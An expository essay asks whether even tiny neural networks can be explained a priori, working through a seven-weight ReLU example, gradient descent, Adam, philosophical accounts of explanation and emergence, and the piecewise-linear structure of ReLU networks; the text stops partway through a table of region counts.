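# Can a neural network be explained a priori? Nonlinear activations, adaptive optimisers and the limits of analytic accounts

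## The argument and the terms it rests on

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the procedure that adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as recognising handwritten digits or continuing a sentence. Engineers write down both the function and the procedure in full. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." Yet engineers mostly find out what a trained network does by running it.

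One line of argument holds that nobody can describe even a very small network mathematically in advance, because its activation functions make it nonlinear and the usual training methods take steps that depend on earlier steps. The argument seems to have no single source. Its parts appear separately in tutorials, course notes and research papers, often by authors who would reject the conclusion.

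### A network with seven numbers

A network small enough to work through by hand takes in one number x, passes it to two hidden neurons, and puts out one number:

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c

Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by a weight (w), adds a constant (b), and applies the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit) to the result. ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The output multiplies each neuron's value by a further weight (v), adds the two products, and adds a final constant (c). The network therefore has seven adjustable numbers, and this report calls all of them weights, including the constants.

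Suppose w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, b₂ = −1, v₁ = 2, v₂ = −3 and c = 0.5. For the input x = 2, the first neuron outputs ReLU(2) = 2 and the second outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. The network's output is 2·2 − 3·1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

If we remove the two ReLUs and keep the numbers, the formula becomes 2x − 3(x − 1) + 0.5, which simplifies to 3.5 − x, a straight line. Without a nonlinear activation function, the hidden layer does no more than multiply x by one number and add another. With the ReLUs, the output stays at 0.5 for negative x, rises with slope 2 until x = 1, and then falls with slope −1. Networks have activation functions so that their output can bend in this way.

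Real networks are larger. Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, uses a teaching example with three inputs, hidden layers of five and four neurons, and three outputs, for a total of 59 weights. Large language models have billions, but their construction is the same. Each layer computes weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each, and passes the results to the next layer.

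### How training sets the numbers

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Alasmary uses half the squared difference between the output and the target. If the seven-number network should give 1 at x = 2 but gives 1.5, its loss on that example is ½(1 − 1.5)² = 0.125. The loss over many examples is the average of their individual losses.

Gradient descent then calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Together these slopes form the gradient, and each weight moves a small step in the direction opposite to its slope. For v₁ the slope is the error times the value of the neuron it multiplies, 0.5·2 = 1. For w₂ it is the error times v₂ times x, or 0.5·(−3)·2 = −3. With a step size (the learning rate) of 0.01, v₁ goes from 2 to 1.99 and w₂ from 1 to 1.03. After the other five weights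 move in the same way, the output at x = 2 is about 1.145 and the loss has dropped from 0.125 to about 0.011. Training repeats this process thousands or millions of times.

The slope for w₂ contains v₂. In general, the change in any one weight depends on the current values of many others, so nobody can work out how one weight changes during training without also tracking the others. In the course notes *The Learning Mechanics Introduction to Neural Networks*, Rhee calls this coupled dynamics and lists it among the main reasons networks are hard to study.

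Theorists often replace the small steps of gradient descent with continuous motion by letting the learning rate shrink to zero. The weights then follow a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. This idealisation, called gradient flow, lets theorists use calculus instead of tracking each step separately.

In practice, the initial weights are random. A computer draws them from a simple probability distribution using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces its whole sequence from one starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same initial weights.

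Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient. Adam, a widely used optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into steps), also uses past gradients, through running averages that it updates at each step.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument uses two more terms. An a priori explanation is one derived without observing the network's behaviour. An a posteriori explanation comes from running the network, experimenting on it and generalising from the results.

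1. An a priori explanation of a network requires an analytic description of it, that is, one derived by mathematics.
2. Nonlinear activation functions such as ReLU rule out an analytic description, either of the function the network computes or of the training that produced it.
3. Optimisers with memory, such as Adam, rule out an analytic description of training.
4. Even very small networks have nonlinear activation functions, and people train them with such optimisers.
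5. So even very small networks have no a priori explanation.

The conclusion follows only if "analytic description" means the same thing throughout the argument and the description that premises 2 and 3 rule out is the one that premise 1 requires. Neither condition is guaranteed. Premise 2 in particular joins two claims with an "or", one about the trained function and one about the training that produces it, and different authors have made them.

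*Visual Backpropagation* (2019) makes the claim about the function. Stacked linear layers collapse into one, as they did above when the ReLUs were removed, but nonlinear functions of nonlinear functions "do not in general reduce to known simpler forms".

Alasmary makes a claim about the goal of training, the best possible weights, and compares the problem with linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its higher-dimensional counterpart) to data. In linear regression, the prediction is a linear function of the weights, so setting the gradient to zero gives a system of linear equations. A matrix inverse solves the system and gives the best weights without any training: w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the table of inputs and y is the targets.

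In Alasmary's network, the weights are inside nested sigmoids, which are S-shaped activation functions built from exponentials. Setting the gradient to zero gives nonlinear equations in which the weights cannot be isolated. "There is no algebraic formula that solves these equations," Alasmary writes, adding that a solution would not be unique anyway, because swapping two hidden neurons together with their weights does not change what the network computes. The tutorial offers this only as the reason for using gradient descent.

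In the notes, Rhee tells students more bluntly that a ReLU or a sigmoid will "make exact analytical solutions virtually impossible in the general case". The qualifiers "exact" and "general" matter, because Rhee goes on to teach a method of simplifying and taking limits until a calculation becomes possible.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, gives a broader version of the argument, in which nonlinearity is one difficulty among several. The trained weights depend on the particular random draw of initial weights, the network function and all its derivatives at those weights, the learning algorithm and the training examples, so an analytical expression for the trained weights must account for all of these. The textbook concedes that the problem is hopeless for parameterised functions in general, but sets out to solve it for neural networks.

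Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, come close to saying that some of this applies to small networks. For networks with two layers of weights and no activation function, they derive equations that describe every weight setting that reaches the lowest possible error. For nonlinear networks, they write, a full description "remains analytically intractable, even for two-layer networks". The seven-number network above is a two-layer network in this sense, but their statement is about the complete set of solutions, which is much more than the behaviour of any one network. *Understanding Two-Layer Neural Networks with Smooth Activation Functions* (2025) also opens with the observation that engineers regard such networks as a "black box". Its aim is to construct by hand the kind of solution that gradient descent normally finds.

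Premise 3 depends on what "memory" means. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (2025) defines an algorithm as having memory if its update "depends on the whole history of previous iterates", where an iterate is the weights at one step. The same paper finds "little theoretical knowledge" of how memory steers training towards some solutions over others. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) similarly says that Adam's practical behaviour "remains poorly understood", then offers new results on when Adam converges and why it works. Both papers describe gaps in what theorists have worked out so far, whereas Premise 3 makes the stronger claim that nobody can fill them.

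So premise 2 has some published support, usually qualified, but premise 3 has only these weaker, related claims. None of these authors states premise 1 or draws the conclusion. Premise 1 is more a claim about explanation than about networks, and it depends on what explanation requires, which philosophers have long disputed. Simon and colleagues, who believe a mathematical theory of deep learning is on its way, answer five common reasons for doubting it. These include the claims that decades of work have produced no theory and that large language models are too complicated for one, but not an argument from ReLU and Adam.

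### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument's appeal comes from conflating four properties. A system is *deterministic* if its starting state fixes everything it does afterwards. Its behaviour has a *closed form* if someone can write it as an expression built from finitely many standard operations. The system is *predictable* if someone can forecast its behaviour to a stated accuracy. It is *explainable* if someone can say why it behaves as it does.

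The Sun, the Earth and the Moon show that a system can be deterministic, predictable and explainable without having a general closed-form solution. Under Newton's laws, the positions and velocities of three bodies at one moment determine their motion from then on, but no general closed form gives their later positions. Astronomers instead compute the motion in small steps and can predict eclipses decades ahead. They can also explain an eclipse to a child. Three stars of similar mass on close, tangled orbits follow the same law, also without a general formula, but a tiny error in their starting positions can soon ruin the forecast. Gravity still explains why the stars move as they do, even when their positions can't be predicted.

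A formula does not guarantee predictability either. Suppose we start with a number x₀ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace x with 4x(1 − x). The value after n rounds has a closed form, sin²(2ⁿ·arcsin √x₀). Because of the factor 2ⁿ, any error in the starting angle, arcsin √x₀, doubles every round. An error in the tenth decimal place grows to about the size of the angle itself in some 33 rounds, after which the formula is useless for prediction if x₀ was measured only to that precision.

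People made predictions without explanations long before either case. Babylonian astronomers successfully forecast lunar eclipses using a cycle of about eighteen years that they had found in their records, though they had no theory of orbits. In this report's terms, their knowledge was a posteriori.

A neural network with fixed weights is deterministic in the sense defined above, because it returns the same output for the same input provided the computer does the arithmetic the same way. A chatbot can still give different answers to the same question because the software around the network picks words at random, using the probabilities the network outputs. Training is also deterministic if one fixes the data, the seed for every random choice, and the arithmetic. This holds for Adam too, because its running averages start from known values and follow a fixed rule.

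The condition on arithmetic matters in practice because computers round, so the order of an addition can change the last digit. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different answers. Fast hardware does not always add in the same order. For this reason, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) warn in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* that researchers cannot always restore a training run to an earlier state exactly.

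The conclusion of the five-step argument rules out an explanation, but the quoted authors mostly deny a closed form or an exact solution. Only Premise 1 connects these claims, through the phrase "analytic description", which could mean a closed form or any account derived by mathematics, including approximations.

### Two places to start from

An a priori account has to begin with something known, and there are two candidates.

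One starting point is the specification, which is everything settled before training begins: the architecture (how many neurons, in what layers, with which activation function), the data, the loss, the learning rule and the rule for drawing the initial weights. Starting here means predicting what training will produce without running it. If the random seed is known, the aim is to predict one particular trained network, but if only the rule for drawing weights is known, the aim is to predict a distribution of possible networks. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin take on the second task, aiming to calculate the probability distribution over trained functions, given the learning algorithm and the training data.

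The other is the trained weights. Here the question is what function these particular numbers compute, and someone who deduces the answer without running the network on inputs has also given an a priori account. The slopes of the seven-number network were deduced from its weights in this way.

Premise 3 and the part of premise 2 about training are obstacles only for someone who starts from the specification, because two networks with the same architecture and weights compute the same function, whether Adam produced the weights or someone entered them by hand. The part of premise 2 about the computed function is an obstacle from either starting point.

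People who say that nobody understands neural networks often mean that we can explain them neither from the specification nor from the weights. SE Gyges describes both failures in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, a blog post about large language models. No one can read the training code and work out what poem the finished model will write, and Gyges admits to not knowing how the model's matrices of weights produce the poem, even though all of them are open to inspection. Gyges attributes the difficulty to scale, because no one can hold millions or billions of connected numbers in mind at once. A network of seven numbers poses no such difficulty, so an argument meant to cover it must rest on the nonlinearity and the optimiser.

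## What counts as explaining a network

According to Premise 1, any a priori explanation requires an analytic description. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about what an explanation has to do, and some of their answers don't require formulas.

It helps to ask first what makes a network hard to explain. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, has examined the commonly proposed reasons one at a time, including nonlinearity and step-by-step training.

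### Where opacity comes from

Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. It is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its weights. Similarly, a doctor can justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer.

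Writers on the subject have blamed five properties of networks:

- size, meaning the sheer number of weights
- continuity, meaning that networks compute with continuous quantities rather than discrete symbols
- nonlinearity
- instrumentality, meaning that nobody decided beforehand what the hidden neurons stand for
- incrementality, meaning that training takes in the data in small batches, one after another, in some particular order

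Søgaard tests each of these properties by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. He uses a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, and a naive Bayes classifier, which combines simple probabilities, such as how often a given word turns up in favourable reviews.

Size alone can make a model inference-opaque, since nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested questions. It is not enough for training-opacity, because each number in even an enormous naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data. Søgaard argues that continuity causes neither kind of opacity, since naive Bayes already works with continuous probabilities and people understand small classifiers of this kind. He argues the same for instrumentality. A physicist calculates momentum by multiplying velocity by mass,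 which is itself volume times density, and a hidden neuron that combines two inputs is no harder to understand than this calculation.

### Nonlinearity

Nonlinearity matters most for premise 2, and Søgaard finds that it causes neither kind of opacity. A single ReLU works like an income tax with an allowance, where people pay nothing up to a threshold and a fixed rate on income above it. Decision trees are also nonlinear. In one of his examples, red cylinders and blue boxes belong to class 1, while red boxes and blue cylinders belong to class 0. No weighted sum of colour and shape can separate these classes, but the rule can be stated in one sentence.

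A sequence of ReLUs can be worked out case by case, as a single ReLU can. Søgaard illustrates this with two thresholds. Let f(x) be 3x + 4 when x is above 30 and x otherwise, and let g(x) be 4f(x) + 3 when f(x) is above 15 and x otherwise. Then g(x) is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 beyond. (These functions jump at their thresholds, which a ReLU does not do, but the cases are worked out the same way.) This method also gave the three straight pieces of the seven-number network. Longer sequences take more work, and Søgaard attributes the extra difficulty to size.

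That last step seems too quick. Without activation functions, even a network with one input, one output and a million weights reduces to a straight line, which two numbers can describe, so the number of weights is no real obstacle to explaining it. With ReLUs, the weights no longer reduce this way, so nonlinearity is part of the reason that size matters in a large network. A test that adds one property at a time to a small model can't detect this effect.

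Søgaard considers the objection that opacity comes from the five properties in combination. He answers that some networks lack some of these properties, and that other transparent methods are both instrumental and incremental. Neither point addresses size and nonlinearity together. His result is better supported for very small networks, the case premise 4 covers. He found no inference-opaque small model in the literature and offers the bold hypothesis that none exist. He concedes that he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

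### The order of the data

Incrementality is the only property that Søgaard says causes training-opacity. A toy model with a single weight w illustrates the idea. Suppose that each training step moves w halfway towards a number y, which is gradient descent on the loss ½(w − y)² with a learning rate of 0.5. If w starts at 0 and the numbers are 1 and then 3, w moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If 3 comes first, w moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. The average of the two numbers, the kind of statistic that naive Bayes relies on, is 2 in either order.

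Søgaard concludes that even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because each weight depends on perhaps millions of examples, seen in a random order that nobody recorded. He makes an exception for procedures guaranteed to give the same result in any order, such as one algorithm for building decision trees. He thinks that how the weights were obtained does not affect inference-opacity. Random initialisation could, though it is extremely unlikely, produce exactly the weights that training would have reached, and the two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand.

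This supports premise 3 only a little, because a procedure can depend on its history and still have an exact formula. The toy model's final weight, for example, is a quarter of the first number plus half of the second, and the formula extends to any quantity of numbers. The expert in Søgaard's example fails because the record is missing. Søgaard accepts that the history is inaccessible only when nobody has kept it, and an engineer who saves the data, the seed and the settings has kept it. The effect is also not specific to Adam, because plain gradient descent on small batches is already sensitive to the order of the batches.

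### Rival standards of explanation

Under Søgaard's definitions, an expert should be able to follow the account, but other writers set different standards.

Premise 1 sounds most like an older view, on which explaining something means deriving it from laws. In the classic version, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave in 1948, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. This standard is demanding, but it does not require a closed form. We deduced the seven-number network's output of 1.5 at x = 2 from its weights and the definition of ReLU, and a calculation with a billion steps would also be a deduction. But a deduction is not always an explanation. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

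Another standard is that an explanation must be much shorter than the thing it describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. A table of a pendulum's positions can run to any length, but one equation and the starting conditions reproduce all of it. Random noise has no such summary, so there is nothing in it to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that shortness is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but explains it no better.

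Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, treat compactness as necessary for understanding, at least so far, and doubt that powerful networks will ever be compact. Their easy case is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Image classifiers of the time did not readily shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the shrunken versions either.

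Their reason is that the world itself is full of detail. People know that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Facts like these can't be derived from a principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. If this is right, the obstacle to a short description comes from the data, not from ReLU or Adam, and a small network trained on a simple rule might compress very well. The evidence is also limited to what compression methods had achieved by 2019, so it doesn't prove that shorter descriptions don't exist.

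Lillicrap and Kording argue that nobody can say how a trained network tells cats from dogs, except by pointing to its weights and operations. They settle for understanding its architecture, loss and learning rule, which can be written down in a few pages of code. Students learn these recipes and engineers adapt them to new problems, which nobody can do with a bare list of weights. Lillicrap and Kording include Adam among the components that are "easily expressed in small human understandable equations", so by their standard we already understand the optimiser.

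The recipe is available before training, so it counts as a weak kind of a priori knowledge. An engineer can use it to produce a network that recognises cats, but not to predict the final weights or what the network will do with an unusual photograph.

### Explaining by mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. An explanation should concern the network itself, not the chatbot or other software built around it. It should refer to things that really exist, not convenient fictions. It should give an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. And evidence should be able to prove it wrong.

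They also distinguish an explanation that gets a network's outputs right from one that gets its workings right. The seven-number network makes the difference easy to see. Its function is 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5, but the following expression gives exactly the same output for every x:

2.5 − ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(1 − x) + 2·ReLU(−x)

At x = 2 both give 1.5. The original network computes this with two neurons, with values 2 and 1, whereas the alternative uses three, with values 1, 0 and 0. Someone who explained the original network with the second expression would predict every output correctly but be wrong about how the network produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the intermediate values too, at least closely, so even an exact formula for the whole function would not be enough by itself.

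They describe interpretability as a "strange science". Its objects are formal, like those of mathematics, and its researchers know every weight, can compute any output and can alter any part of the network. Yet they work like naturalists, making observations and then trying to refute their own conjectures. Most of their explanations are therefore a posteriori. But a mechanism deduced from the weights would meet the standard as well as one found by experiment, and researchers have combined the two methods to reverse-engineer circuits (groups of neurons that carry out an identifiable step).

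People may find a network's mechanisms without being able to understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field depends on Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand everything, or at least most things, that matter to how a network behaves. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no human could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that it is true, leaving that to later work.

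### Opacity, emergence and irreducibility

None of these standards requires a formula. The best philosophical support for premise 1 comes from writers who think that the only way to learn what some systems do is to run them.

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge, such as the steps that justify its result. It is *essentially* opaque if that person could never know them all, given the kind of creature they are. He argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they go through too many steps, too fast, for any person or group to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* notes that scientists sometimes use step-by-step simulation because they cannot solve a model's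 equations analytically, either in principle or only in practice. Humphreys writes that finding analytic solutions would remove the opacity of the relation between the model and its application.

This is the closest that any of these philosophers comes to premise 1, but Humphreys holds that an analytic solution is enough to remove opacity, whereas premise 1 requires that nothing else is enough. He is also writing about simulation, not neural networks. His account extends naturally to networks with billions of weights, but not to small ones like the seven-number network, where anyone can check every step with a pencil.

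Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, makes a stronger claim about systems made of many small parts. He calls a large-scale feature of such a system weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". He thinks this is a fact about the system rather than about human limitations, so even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through the steps, though it would do so faster than we do.

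His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off debris, and it is not obvious from the rule whether it will grow for ever. When people ran it, the pattern settled down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

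Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, there was no other way to find this out. He makes a stronger claim about the Game of Life as a whole. Because the grid can imitate any computer, Turing's work on the halting problem (the problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop) implies that no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down. Bedau has no comparable result for neural networks, and only lists "connectionist modelling", an older term for work with them, among the sciences where he thinks weak emergence is common.

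Weak emergence fits some questions about networks better than others. A trained network turns an input into an output in a fixed number of layers, so even where running it is the only option, the run is short. We can also work out from the weights of the seven-number network, without trying any inputs, that its output peaks at 2.5 when x = 1. Training looks more like the Game of Life, since it can take millions of steps and each depends on the one before. But to show that trained weights are weakly emergent, someone would have to rule out every derivation that skips steps, and Bedau does not attempt that.

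A later revision of his account would help the argument even less. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* argues that, besides there being no shortcut, the large-scale features must be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full record can capture them. Anything weakly emergent in this sense therefore already has the kind of short description that other writers want from an explanation.

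Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its result takes at least as much work as going through its steps. In his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he argues that machine learning succeeds by picking out irreducible processes that happen to do the job. He concludes that we should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of the results or a traditional mathematical science of machine learning.

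Wolfram's evidence comes mostly from models simpler than neural networks. One is a grid in which every cell turns black or white according to one of two fixed rules. The goal is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly switches the rule at one randomly chosen place and keeps the change if the result is no further from the goal. This crude search reaches the goal easily. Most of the solutions look tangled, with no visible mechanism, and different runs find different solutions. Wolfram got similar results when he trained such grids to compute a simple mathematical function. He also plotted the internal values of small ordinary neural networks, including one with about 100 weights, and found them hard to interpret.

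These experiments show that a blind search often finds solutions that look complicated, but not that the solutions are irreducible. Wolfram says only that we can expect irreducibility, and a process can look complicated even when it has a shortcut that nobody has noticed. His own example gives some reason for caution, because he could also build a simple solution to the 50-step problem by hand, by putting one of the two rules in a single well-chosen place. The task therefore allowed an understandable solution, although the search usually missed it. Wolfram also extends his findings from random switching in a grid to gradient descent in a network by analogy.

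The philosopher of science Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi doubts that irreducibility would prevent prediction even where it holds. His *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022) considers several precise meanings of Wolfram's term. One equates irreducibility with the lack of a closed form, which is the meaning the argument about networks needs. He refutes this definition with the example of bacteria that divide once per generation. A slow program counts every division separately and needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n, while a faster one doubles the total n times. Even if nobody knew the formula 2ⁿ, the doubling program would predict the result long before the slow program finished, so the lack of a formula does not rule out a shortcut.

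The other meanings yield real but narrow limits. The halting problem rules out a single method that works for every case, but it allows many methods that each work for a large class of cases. A problem that is too slow to solve exactly may still have a good approximation that is quick to compute. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, irreducibility can exclude only prediction for all cases, over unlimited time or with perfect precision. No science, including astronomy, meets that standard.

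### Laws for aggregates

A system's behaviour can also be hard to predict in detail but easy to describe overall. Bedau gives an example from the Game of Life. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and in most cases the only way to tell whether a given starting grid will soon produce one is to run it. But we can run many random grids, measure how often gliders appear, and state the result as a law that a random grid soon produces a glider with probability k. This law is a posteriori because it rests on observation.

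Laws of this kind can be a priori too. Under the earlier rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x), a tiny error in the starting number soon ruins any forecast. Yet we can prove from the rule, without any simulation, that for almost every starting number the sequence spends one third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. The proof uses the angle arcsin √x, which lies between 0 and 90 degrees. Each step doubles the angle and, if the result is over 90, subtracts the result from 180. Repeating this spreads the angles evenly over the range. Numbers below 0.25 have angles below 30 degrees, which is a third of the range.

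Physics is the usual model for such hopes. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but temperature and pressure obey simple laws. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a complete record of every molecule's movements in water would be a mountain of computer tape in which no one would recognise turbulence or temperature. The full derivation would therefore be a worse explanation than the summary.

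Lillicrap and Kording warn against relying on this comparison. They are writing about the brain, where each cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life, whereas the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past. The weights of a trained network look more like the brain in this respect. Before training, however, the neurons in a layer typically get their weights from the same random rule, so they are as interchangeable as atoms until training makes them different. How well the comparison with a gas holds may depend on how different they become.

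A simple law for an aggregate can also be too simple to be useful. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on rule 110, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life that can also imitate any computer. They merged neighbouring cells into larger blocks and could then describe patterns of this kind with much simpler rules whose behaviour is easy to predict. One of the simpler rules he mentions is rule 0, which turns every cell white, so its result is perfectly predictable but leaves out nearly everything of interest.

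Wolfram has the same worry about his own position. He accepts that every irreducible system contains pockets where shortcuts exist, and calls this an "important loophole". Large networks already show smooth regularities, such as in how the loss falls during training, but he doubts that these reveal anything about how a network processes information. So he and researchers in learning mechanics, a programme that looks for mathematical laws of training, disagree less about whether simple laws exist than about whether those laws will concern anything people want to know.

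### What premise 1 can bear

If an "analytic description" is any account derived by mathematics, including approximate accounts, case-by-case accounts and laws for aggregates, then premise 1 is close to a truism, because an a priori explanation is already a derivation. But premises 2 and 3 must then rule out all of these accounts. If the phrase means a closed form, premises 2 and 3 are easier to defend, but premise 1 loses its support, because no standard described here requires a closed form.

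The table shows what each standard requires of someone offering an explanation. Some researchers also apply a more practical test by checking whether the explanation helps them estimate a network's average output.

| Standard | What it demands | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation from laws | A deduction of the network's behaviour from general laws and the particular conditions, in any number of steps | A regularity that someone has observed but cannot derive |
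| Short description | A description much shorter than the network or its record of behaviour, from which someone can recover what it does | The full list of weights, or a compressed file that nobody can interpret |
| Causal mechanism | The steps that the network itself takes from input to output, stated so that evidence could refute them | A formula that matches the outputs but not the intermediate values |
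| An account a person can follow | An expert can say, after inspecting the network, why its inputs lead to its outputs | A correct derivation too long for anyone to take in |
| Compact training recipe | The architecture, loss and learning rule, in a form that people can teach, reuse and adapt | The trained weights without the procedure that produced them |

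## What ReLU and its variants do to the function a network computes

Part of premise 2 is that nonlinear activation functions rule out an analytic description of the function a network computes. We can test this on a trained network. Its weights no longer change, so we can ignore Adam.

### A linear formula for each pattern of active neurons

A ReLU neuron is active if its weighted sum is positive. It in effect multiplies that sum by 1 when active and by 0 when inactive. Both operations are linear, so the nonlinearity comes only from the switch between them.

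For a network with one hidden layer, let x be the list of inputs, W₁ and b₁ the weights and constants of the hidden layer, and W₂ and b₂ those of the output. The network computes

f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Now take one input and note which neurons are active. Let S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. For this input, ReLU(W₁x + b₁) equals S(W₁x + b₁), so

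f(x) = (W₂SW₁)x + (W₂Sb₁ + b₂)

Everything in the brackets is a fixed number, so the network is a single linear formula plus a constant. The formula holds for every input that activates the same neurons. These inputs form a linear region. A region ends where some neuron's weighted sum crosses zero, so a list of linear inequalities describes it exactly.

In the seven-number network, both neurons are active at x = 2. The slope is 2·1 + (−3)·1 = −1 and the constant is 2·0 + (−3)·(−1) + 0.5 = 3.5, so the formula is 3.5 − x. This is the same line we got earlier by removing the ReLUs, because an active ReLU outputs its input unchanged. At x = 0.5, only the first neuron is active, so the formula is 2x + 0.5.

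The absolute value is an even simpler case, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The hidden weights are 1 and −1, the output weights are both 1, and the constants are zero. When x is positive, only the first neuron is active and W₂SW₁ = 1·1 = 1, so f(x) = x. When x is negative, only the second is active and W₂SW₁ = 1·(−1) = −1, so f(x) = −x. Two neurons have four possible activation patterns, but no input activates both, and both are inactive only at x = 0, where the two formulas agree.

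*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) proves by induction that a ReLU network with any number of layers applies the same linear formula to all inputs that activate the same neurons. With two hidden layers, the formula multiplies x by W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁, where S₁ and S₂ record which neurons are active in each layer. A network has finitely many neurons, and so finitely many patterns of active neurons, which means that a finite list of linear formulas covers every possible input.

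Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, call a list of this kind a closed form. Anyone who objects that a list of cases is not really a formula can do without the cases, because ReLU(z) = (z + √(z²))/2. Substituting this into the seven-number network gives

f(x) = 2 − 0.5x + √(x²) − 1.5·√((x − 1)²)

This uses only arithmetic and square roots, and the same substitution works in every ReLU network. So if "analytic description" means a closed form, premise 2 is false of the function a ReLU network computes.

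### How long the list can get

The list can be extremely long, and a function called the tent map shows how quickly it can grow. On inputs between 0 and 1, the tent map is

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The tent map T(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. A layer of two ReLU neurons computes T, and a second layer of two can apply T again to the result. T(T(x)) rises to 1 at x = ¼, returns to 0 at ½, rises to 1 again at ¾ and returns to 0 at 1, so it has four straight pieces.

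Each further layer doubles the number of linear pieces. The first tent map stretches the left half of the inputs over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the right half over the same range in reverse. Whatever the later layers do to that range therefore appears twice in the final graph, the second time as a mirror image. With two neurons per layer, L layers give 2^L pieces, so ten layers (20 neurons) give 1,024 and thirty layers (60 neurons) give more than a billion.

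This growth requires depth. In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so twenty neurons give at most 21 pieces. With two inputs, each neuron divides the plane along a straight line, and twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions. Both numbers are far below the 1,048,576 on/off patterns that twenty neurons would have if every combination were possible.

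A function with many pieces can still have a short description. The ten-layer tent network outputs the distance from 1,024x to the nearest even whole number, a description that replaces 1,024 separate formulas. For x = 0.3, 1,024x is 307.2, which is 0.8 away from 308, so the output is 0.8. We found this description because we built the network and knew its pattern, but there is no guarantee that we can find one for a trained network.

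### How many regions networks usually have

The doubling also depends on carefully chosen weights. Suppose we halve the output weights in every layer, so that each one computes ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½). The first layer's output now peaks at ½. Later layers bend only at ½, which their input never exceeds, so they pass it on unchanged, and ten layers give two pieces instead of 1,024.

Boris Hanin and David Rolnick reported in 2019 that deep ReLU networks have "surprisingly few activation patterns". *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2025) cites this among several works that found far fewer regions in practice than the theoretical limit, but adds that even very small networks can have a great many.

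Newer estimates show how large the gap is. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) compares estimated numbers of regions, averaged over five random seeds, with a theoretical upper bound. These are its results for networks with 128 neurons in each layer:

| Layers | Estimated regions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,399 | 66 million |
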